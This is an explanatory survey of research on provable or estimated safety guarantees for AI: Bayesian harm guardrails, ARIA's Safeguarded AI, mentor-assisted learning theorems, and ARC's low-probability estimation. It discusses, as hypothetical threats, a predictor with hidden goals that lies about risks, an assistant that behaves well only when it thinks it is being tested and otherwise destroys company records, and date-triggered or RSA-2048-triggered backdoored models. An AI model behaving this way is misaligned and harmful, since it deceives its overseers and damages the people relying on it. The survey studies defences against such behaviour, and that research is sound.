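The method offers an attractive defense against one kind of tampering, interference with the sensors that record harm. Suppose one theory predicts harm, and another predicts only whether the sensors will record harm. Both make the same predictions about the data until the recording fails, so earlier evidence cannot separate them. With a small enough α, S contains both. If the first theory counts interference with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to interfere.

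Limiting the excess caution remains an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. It began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine UK teams that were to develop quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

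ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million effort to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year exceeded his expectations, and that he now expects many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the programme's help.

ARIA also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. Ammann adds in the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

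The programme now concentrates on using AI to prove things about other software and hardware. The £18 million went to an open-source toolkit, which is meant to provide a common language for world models, storage where many AI agents can work on proofs at once, and interfaces for people to audit specifications. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call for further proposals, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles and to state the threats and assumptions behind each proof, while a separate team attacks the finished systems.

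The best evidence for this approach comes from HACMS, an earlier American programme run by DARPA. According to Ammann, its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This shows that proofs about software can be valuable in physical machines, although the components were conventional software, not learned systems.

ARIA's own reported results are more preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but it does not yet demonstrate an AI system that runs a supply chain with a proven bound on harm.

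### LawZero's honest predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, is developing the Bayesian approach. Its proposed Scientist AI would predict the consequences of actions without pursuing goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio writes that such a predictor could estimate whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm, and a guardrail could reject the action if it is.

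A predictor with hidden goals could lie about those risks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method intended to prevent this. Most text would first be labeled as a record of what someone claimed, so that the predictor learns to explain human statements rather than imitate them. The predictor would then be trained to match the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset, and never rewarded for what happens after people use its predictions.

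Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. For a serious harm to get past the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this and that nothing in the training favours them. The result depends on both points, and neither is established for a large neural network.

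The argument covers hidden goals but explicitly excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also evaluates safety against the Bayesian posterior instead of the real world, so the gap that δ measures remains. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor could approve a catastrophic action.

The new design is also less cautious than the 2024 bound in one respect: it averages risk over theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, while the earlier bound uses the most pessimistic plausible theory. If a theory with a 1 percent posterior probability predicts certain disaster and all the others predict none, the average risk is 1 percent, but the earlier guardrail would put the risk at 100 percent if it counted that theory as plausible. Averaging blocks fewer harmless actions but gives up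 the earlier bound's protection when the true theory currently looks improbable. In the 2024 simulation, a guardrail based on the average prevented all deaths at strict thresholds, but the agent often died at looser ones.

So far, LawZero's case is mainly mathematical. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for the text-labelling step but does not give a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

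In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that his recent research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that April, he told Wiblin that the predictor could also become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Wiblin reports two criticisms of the approach, that it would be less technically solid in practice and that it might arrive too late to matter because leading AI is advancing so quickly and costs so much to match. Experiments at scale could help settle the first. The second is a serious concern for any slow research programme, and rapid AI progress has already led ARIA to abandon much of its original plan.

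## Guarantees for learners that can ask for help

A system that starts work in an unfamiliar place has to learn while it acts, and one mistake along the way may be irreversible. Some learning theorists want a guarantee that attaches to the learning procedure and holds in every environment of a stated class, so that nobody has to know in advance which environment is the real one. Their main measure is regret, the shortfall against the best policy:

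regret = (expected reward of the best policy for the environment) − (expected reward of the learner).

If total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average shortfall per step goes to zero, and the learner has in effect learned its environment. No procedure can achieve this in every environment if some environments contain traps, states from which an agent can never recover good performance.

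### Two doors

Suppose a learner faces two doors that look alike. Behind one, every step earns a reward of 1. Behind the other is a trap, where every step earns 0. Waiting outside also earns 0. The trap is behind the left door in one possible world and behind the right door in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical.

The learner sees the same things in both worlds until it opens a door, so it has the same probability p of opening the left door in both, and the same probability q of opening the right one. Its expected regret over T steps is at least (1 − q)T if the trap is on the left and at least (1 − p)T if it is on the right. Since p + q is at most 1, one of these bounds is at least T/2. A learner that is sure to open a door falls into the trap with probability at least one half in one of the worlds, while a learner that never opens a door never gets the reward in either.

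Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example and notes that most regret theorems avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume that there are no traps. Others let the agent start again after each episode, or compare it only with the best it could still do from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out that an agent in a trap counts as successful by this last standard, because all its actions are equally good. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for this standard eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions.

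These assumptions are reasonable for a video game but not for surgery or a spacecraft. The learner needs some prior knowledge about what is dangerous. People have this knowledge for the tasks they can do themselves, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Kosoy's solution lets the learner hand individual decisions to a mentor, a trusted source of safe actions, and learn from what the mentor does. In the two-door example, asking the mentor once is enough. Christiano's "learning with catastrophes" instead relies on a detector that can recognise a catastrophe, whereas a mentor only has to avoid one.

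### Acting only where the mentor might

Kosoy's agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. From time to time it draws one at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action in the same state under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it; otherwise, the mentor chooses. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and the main risk is that it will discard the true one.

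The mentor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and in every state it must have some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. It can otherwise be quite poor at the task, and the agent can learn to do much better.

If H is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, the average regret is at most proportional to H^(−1/4), and the number of questions grows like H^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times longer therefore lowers the limit on average regret tenfold and raises the number of questions about tenfold. The result is impressive for an agent that gets only one attempt, but it covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must tune the agent in advance to a chosen horizon.

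The limit on regret also grows as N^(3/2). With 1,024 hypotheses, and leaving out the theorem's other factors, the limit is uninformative until H exceeds about 10¹⁸. The thousand companies that use the server assistant would together need about 300 million years to issue that many commands. The agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not show that it will. Low average regret also does not rule out catastrophe. An agent with a 1 percent chance of falling into a trap at the start could still have an average regret of only 1 percent of the maximum.

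### Pessimism and unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, limit the probability of catastrophe more directly. Their agent can have infinitely many world models, or hypotheses about the world. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

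This pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also needs a mentor. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It asks for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero.

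Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. It limits the probability that the agent will ever be the one to cause E for the first time:

Pr[the agent causes E first] ≤ (1 − β)/w.

The number w is the agent's initial belief in a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can make this model less likely relative to the true one, so if β is close enough to 1, the agent probably keeps this model among the plausible ones. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

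The designers do not have to define catastrophe, because the argument applies to every event simple enough for the agent's models to represent, including catastrophes that people would not recognise immediately. But the agent has to be extremely cautious. If w is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1 percent requires β to be at least 99.999999 percent. As in Ebtekar and Cohen's later theorem, the guarantee also makes the agent unlikely to cause good events that have no precedent.

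The agent can still improve on its mentor in ordinary ways. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent comes to choose heads more than half the time. However, their performance results do not bound how long this takes, and the agent is intractable unless its set of models is very simple.

### Imitating the mentor

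An agent could instead try to imitate the mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses an imitator that can never start over. The imitator considers many models of the mentor and keeps the plausible ones, using the same rule that Bengio and colleagues later used for their guardrail. Under this rule, a smaller α keeps more models.

For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability any of these models gives it. Suppose two models remain for the server assistant. One predicts that the mentor will restart a program with probability 90 percent and install an update with probability 10 percent, and the other predicts 60 and 40 percent. The imitator then restarts the program with probability 60 percent, installs the update with probability 10 percent, and asks the mentor with the remaining 30 percent. As long as one of the remaining models is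 correct, the imitator acting alone never takes an action with a higher probability than the mentor would. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the correct model never leaves the list, where w is now the imitator's initial belief in that model.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often, and that events that are extremely unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the imitator. But the bounds are very weak. Suppose there are two possible actions, w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, so the correct model stays on the list with 99 percent probability. The theorem then allows the imitator to ask at every step for about 5 × 10³¹ steps. Over a million steps, the upper bound on the probability of a bad event is above 1, and so rules out nothing, unless the mentor's own probability of causing the event has more than 100 trillion zeros after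 the decimal point.

The imitator did far better in a small simulation. It had to learn how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million models of her preferences. Clients left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 percent of recommendations, an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. But the simulation was designed so that the correct model was among those the imitator started with, which Cohen and colleagues recognise is often unrealistic. They also have no general advice on choosing α.

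### When a learner can stop asking

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent never observes how risky its actions are, and learns only from what the mentor does. They therefore need an assumption that lets the agent apply an answer to new situations, which they call local generalisation. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

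|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is then almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The constant L limits how quickly the extra risk grows with the distance between the two situations.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, in the worst case its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as T grows, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. With L equal to 1, the dangerous action never carries a risk above one in 20,000. But an agent that asks only 100 questions in a million steps has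 to guess in almost every section, and it picks the dangerous action in about half of them. The small risks add up, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Simplicity has two standard measures. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations to which the policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible pattern.

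For example, the class of policies that delete log files older than some fixed age has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can always present a file whose age lies in the range that the learner is still unsure about. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the Littlestone dimension is finite, total regret and the rate of questions both go to zero as T grows. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the environment cannot concentrate too heavily on particular situations.

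The algorithm runs a standard learning method that predicts the mentor's action and occasionally asks the mentor at random times, to check its predictions. Before taking an action, the algorithm finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if that situation is too different from the current one. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk of each one. A longer run can have a lower total risk because the designer sets a stricter similarity threshold for it. The agent then asks more questions overall, although on a smaller share of steps.

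Ignoring constants and logarithms, if n numbers describe each situation, the limit on regret over T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the limit on the share of steps with questions shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). With ten numbers, halving the limit on regret takes a run about two million times longer, and the limit on questions after a billion steps is still about 61 percent of steps. A text-reading assistant would probably need far more than ten numbers to describe a situation.

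Plaut and colleagues had left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions permanently change its surroundings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, under similar assumptions, even with infinitely many states. Earlier regret theorems for learners with mentors, including Kosoy's, required a finite number of states. The proof relies on the agent never observing risk, which means its behaviour can't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophic. The limit on regret therefore holds for the same run under every definition of catastrophe that fits local generalisation. However, regret is measured against the mentor, so the theorem does not show that the agent will learn to do better than the mentor.

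### When the true environment is not on the list

Kosoy's theorem and both theorems by Cohen's teams assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. This is implausible in the open world, which contains the learner itself and other systems at least as complicated. If every hypothesis is wrong, a Bayesian learner can still become very confident in one of them. It might then decide that a dangerous action is safe and stop asking about it.

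Kosoy and others developed infra-Bayesian theory to address this. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some aspects of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the server assistant might assume that at least 90 percent of staff requests are genuine and make no assumption about the others. If H is such a set, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

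min over μ in H of (expected reward of π in μ).

As long as the true world fits the partial description, the agent's expected reward is at least this minimum, however the unmodelled parts behave.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) allows even less complete hypotheses. For each state, a hypothesis can consist of one recommended action and a minimum for the sum of that action's reward and a score for the state it leads to, with no predictions about the other actions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on regret for repeated choices whose outcomes the learner can describe only in this partial way.

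In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents in an environment where the agent has no basis for assigning some of the probabilities. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where the reward is set in advance according to a prediction of the agent's decision.

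These problems have no lasting states, so they contain no traps. Worst-case reasoning also doesn't solve the two-door problem by itself, because either door could lead to the trap if both worlds are possible. An infra-Bayesian agent still needs a mentor or some other source of information.

### From the theorems to trained networks

Guarantees that use a mentor are only as good as the mentor. If a mentor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one within a million steps, and an agent that matches it perfectly will be just as dangerous. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for an application that has no almost perfectly safe mentor. A person can probably be a safe mentor for routine server maintenance, but being a safe mentor is much harder when the agent's earlier actions have produced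 a situation that no person understands.

Attackers may also treat the agent differently from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues' results on keeping bad events unlikely assume that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. An attacker who knows that an AI reads the logs can violate this assumption by forging logs only when the agent is choosing the actions.

Local generalisation is also a strong assumption. Two server names can differ by one character, yet only one of the servers may be safe to wipe. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good measure of similarity would treat these situations as very different, and that the agent only has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. Much of the difficulty then lies in building the detector, which would probably be another learned model with its own blind spots.

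The algorithm also needs too much computation to be practical for rich policy classes, because it keeps a separate score for every policy in a list that approximates the whole class. If the class has VC dimension 10, the run lasts a million steps and each situation is described by a single number, the list could contain up to about 10⁵⁶ policies. Large neural networks can represent far richer classes than this.

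The biggest gap is that developers don't use any of these algorithms to build current AI systems. Ordinary training does not keep a list of hypotheses certain to include the truth, or calculate the worst case over it. A network trained to ask for help may behave like the analysed agents in familiar situations but still fail to ask when it should. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will preserve their results, but nobody has proved this for a large network.

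The basic design, in which an agent acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in others, is still practical. Cohen and colleagues review experiments in which imitators asked for help when they expected to make an error or when several learned models disagreed. The imitators needed relatively few demonstrations and had limited losses, but all the experiments took place in environments that restart after a failure.

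## Estimating failure probability from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano works, wants a method that works on networks trained in the ordinary way. It hopes to use a network's internal structure to calculate the probability that the network will behave catastrophically, without finding an input that causes a catastrophe. Developers could then train the network to lower that calculated probability.

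The quantity to estimate is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D,

where M is the model, C is the catastrophe detector and D is a distribution over inputs. C could itself consist of neural networks, such as a team of trusted AI models that examine each output at length. A detector like this is too slow to check every output in use. But M followed by C is just a larger network, which outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the probability of catastrophe is this network's average output. A capable model might also fool C, but ARC treats that as a separate problem.

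### What a tiny probability can reveal

In its essay on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center argues that even a rough estimate could expose a model that only pretends to be safe. Suppose a server assistant behaves well whenever it judges that developers are testing it, and otherwise destroys its company's records. It will occasionally mistake a test for real use, but if this happens in one test in a trillion, developers will probably never see it. Destroying the records and every backup takes a complicated series of commands, so a harmless assistant would do it by accident far less often than once in a trillion tests. The estimate therefore only has to distinguish a probability of one in a trillion from a much smaller one.

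*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers testing the model today can choose an input distribution D broad enough to give some tiny probability to convincing evidence of that year. They could broaden D by adding random noise to the training inputs, or by using another AI system to generate inputs. A broader D doesn't help if the model predicts a particular input that the developers know nothing about and that D almost never produces. The estimate would then have to include whatever information the model has about its future inputs.

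The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how structure can make such estimates feasible. Suppose C flags an output only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Developers who ran the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. They can instead estimate the three separate probabilities with about three million runs and multiply them.

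The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ per command assumes that the three conditions are independent. A thousand companies that use the server assistant issue 3.65 billion commands a year, so at that rate they would suffer about four catastrophes in a billion years. If the three conditions always occur together, the probability is one in a million and the companies would suffer 3,650 catastrophes a year. Developers would probably detect such a strong correlation in the three million runs, but they would have to find a weaker one that raised the probability only to 10⁻¹² by examining the network's structure.

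### The presumption of independence

ARC's general approach is to treat quantities as independent until there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and then correct the estimate. It calls this chain of reasoning a heuristic argument. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

Consider the formula

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃),

where each variable is true with probability one half. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so the presumption of independence gives 1/16 for the whole formula. But both brackets contain x₂, which makes them more likely to be true together. The formula is true exactly when all three variables are true, so the corrected answer is 1/8.

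Mathematicians already reason like this about questions they cannot settle. A whole number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², which is large enough to predict infinitely many such pairs. The two are not quite independent, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is, but correcting for this doesn't change the prediction. Most mathematicians find the argument convincing, although nobody has proved the conclusion.

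New information about a network can overturn a heuristic argument but not a valid proof. A newly discovered connection can move the heuristic estimate up or down, so a developer who relies on it has no certificate, and the estimate could be wrong. However, it can be much closer to the truth than a provable bound. Gross and colleagues' proofs had to assume that small errors combine in the worst possible way, while a heuristic argument would assume that unrelated errors mostly cancel.

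Estimates of this kind also cannot be accurate for every network. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient computation is at least NP-hard. It illustrates its response to this problem with a model that behaves catastrophically whenever its input solves a certain logic puzzle, a list of clauses that each rule out one eighth of possible inputs. With 1,000 clauses, the presumption of independence gives a probability of catastrophe of (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸.

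If someone picked the clauses at random, this estimate is reasonable, because it equals the average over all puzzles of that kind. If training instead selected a puzzle with many solutions, the estimate could be far too low, but the training process then contained the information that made this puzzle unusual. ARC hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random and to update it throughout training with the same information that shapes the network. The estimate would only have to reflect what training has put into this network, not be accurate for every conceivable network.

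### A trial on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several ways of estimating probabilities too small for ordinary sampling, using three transformers with one, two and four layers. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They give every token in their vocabulary a score, and in this experiment they always chose the token with the highest score. Wu and Hilton treated the choice of one particular token as the "catastrophe".

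The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure how often each token came up. They selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

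Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare output more common. Each occurrence of the target token then counts as p(x)/q(x) occurrences, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under the original distribution and under q. If an input is a thousand times more likely under q, an occurrence it produces counts as a thousandth of one. The simpler method adjusts each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

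The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability without finding an input that produces the target token. The main version records the activations just before the model scores the tokens and splits each record into two parts, the component along one important direction and the rest. It assumes the two parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. A cruder version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to estimate how often the target would score highest.

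Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends only on the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities. These are the averages over the eight distributions, where lower is better:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
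| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On the four-layer model, the best method's loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. A loss of 2.62 corresponds to one about 5 times too low or 36 times too high. Importance sampling was therefore clearly better than extrapolation, and its advantage was greatest on the largest model. Extrapolation improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling, which suggests that the two parts were not really independent.

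Each method was at a disadvantage in the comparison. Extrapolation used the same 65,000 runs for all the target tokens, while importance sampling used new runs for each one. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that the team did not try more advanced sampling methods, which might have done even better. The task was also much simpler than a real catastrophe. A developer worried about a single token could block it, but destroying a company's records takes a long series of actions.

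ARC continued to work on extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a bad input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But if we treat the hash as random, each possible output has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

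This difference also matters in training. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, developers can adjust the parameters to lower it. With importance sampling, which relies on finding bad inputs, this amounts to adversarial training. Wu and Hilton therefore describe minimising an estimated probability as a generalisation of adversarial training. With extrapolation, developers could lower the estimate without finding any bad inputs. This could help with an assistant that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The Alignment Research Center expects its estimates to supply the missing part of relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer has to judge a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody can construct.

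### Matching the accuracy of sampling

In 2025 ARC set itself a more precise goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that a method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

Suppose a developer averages the outputs of N random runs. The expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. If we write N as 1/ε², the developer needs 1/ε² runs to get an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. The Alignment Research Center asks for an estimator G that matches both figures with the help of an explanation π, a description of the network's structure. The conjecture states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting θ of the parameters, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every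 ε above zero:

- G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time one run of the network takes;
- the average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x))² is at most ε² times the average over c of the variance of M(c, x);
- G is mechanistic.

Here the network's input has two parts, c and x. G receives c, the context, and estimates the average output over all possible x.

The context is there to prevent a trivial solution. In ARC's first attempt, G had to estimate a single average, so π could contain the answer for G to copy. In the final statement, G has to answer a question about a randomly chosen c. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ questions, and π is too short to list the answers. For the server assistant, c might describe the company and x the day's requests, so G would have to estimate the risk for any company.

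The error bound holds on average over contexts because accuracy for every context would be too strong a requirement. A context c could be an arbitrary computer program that the network runs on x. Since π cannot depend on c, it would contain no information about how that program works.

ARC uses "mechanistic", which has no formal definition, for estimates that deduce a network's average output from its structure instead of inferring it from examples. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. If G checks 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time, a sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure connects the checked inputs to the others. It could return 1 only if π explained why the output is always 1.

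The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" is a serious gap. Ordinary sampling already meets the time limit and, on average, the error bound, so the principle is interesting only because of that word. ARC says its researchers have clear enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work.

The intuition behind the principle is that a consistent departure from the expected average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits is expected to output 1 half the time but does so 49 percent of the time, a difference that about 10,000 random runs would reveal. Several parts of the circuit might use the same inputs, in which case π can describe the connection and G can calculate its effect. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits, with slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations giving a 1 by chance. Then π can identify those ten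 bits, and G can check all 1,024 combinations. If G can check only 512, it can count the rest as half ones and half zeros, which is still slightly better than sampling.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It would imply, for example, that someone could predict how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and each network's strengths and weaknesses, without having them play.

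A useful method also has to find the explanation. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, every training algorithm T has a matching explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant times as long. E builds π throughout training, as T adjusts the parameters. If E takes exactly as long as T, producing and explaining a network takes twice as much computation as producing it alone, which the Alignment Research Center considers well worthwhile to avoid catastrophe. But this doesn't meet Christiano's original demand for competitiveness, which required the extra computation to shrink towards zero as a share of the total.

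Matching sampling would not be enough to detect rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a small probability p, the variance of the output is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of about p/N for a budget of N runs. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is within this limit whenever p is below about 1/N. With a budget of a million runs, an estimator could therefore miss every catastrophe rarer than about one in a million and still satisfy the principle. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The example of the three conditions makes this plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

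### Cumulant propagation

ARC's clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights, the state a network is in before training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest common type of network, in this state. Each layer of an MLP is a table of weights followed by a function such as ReLU. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over random inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

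The method, cumulant propagation, approximates the distribution of the activations at each layer without running any input through the network. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much quantities vary and how much they vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

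The calculation goes through the network from input to output:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. At each table of weights, it combines the cumulants according to an exact rule. For example, if a unit adds 3 times one input and 4 times another, the variance of the sum is 9 + 16 = 25.
3. At each ReLU, it replaces the function with a series of polynomials chosen to fit the distribution from the previous step, and uses the series to estimate the cumulants of the output. It keeps cumulants up to some order K and drops most of the rest.
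4. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

In the example, the sum has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 5, so its average after ReLU is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 random runs would typically be wrong by about 0.03.

In later layers the activations are no longer exactly Gaussian, but in a wide network they stay close to Gaussian because each unit adds up many small contributions. The squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, or the number of units in each layer. With K equal to 3, doubling the width reduces the squared error about eightfold. The error shrinks this way only because Wu and colleagues make special adjustments for cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. When they removed these adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width.

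They proved that for a fixed number of layers their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order

n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of about n, ignoring constants. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and error targets low enough that sampling would need at least about n² runs. The theorem bounds the average error over random weights, so it does not guarantee a good estimate for every network.

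Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithms on ReLU networks of width 256. They used up to about 17 billion random runs to establish the right answers. With two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), the best versions of the algorithms were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four, they beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tested.

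These figures count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because the team made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

The results for rare events are the most relevant to catastrophe. The team changed each network's last layer so that it indicated whether a value exceeded a high threshold, and estimated how often this would happen. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical relative error was under 30 percent at probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million, and it beat sampling and three other methods down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

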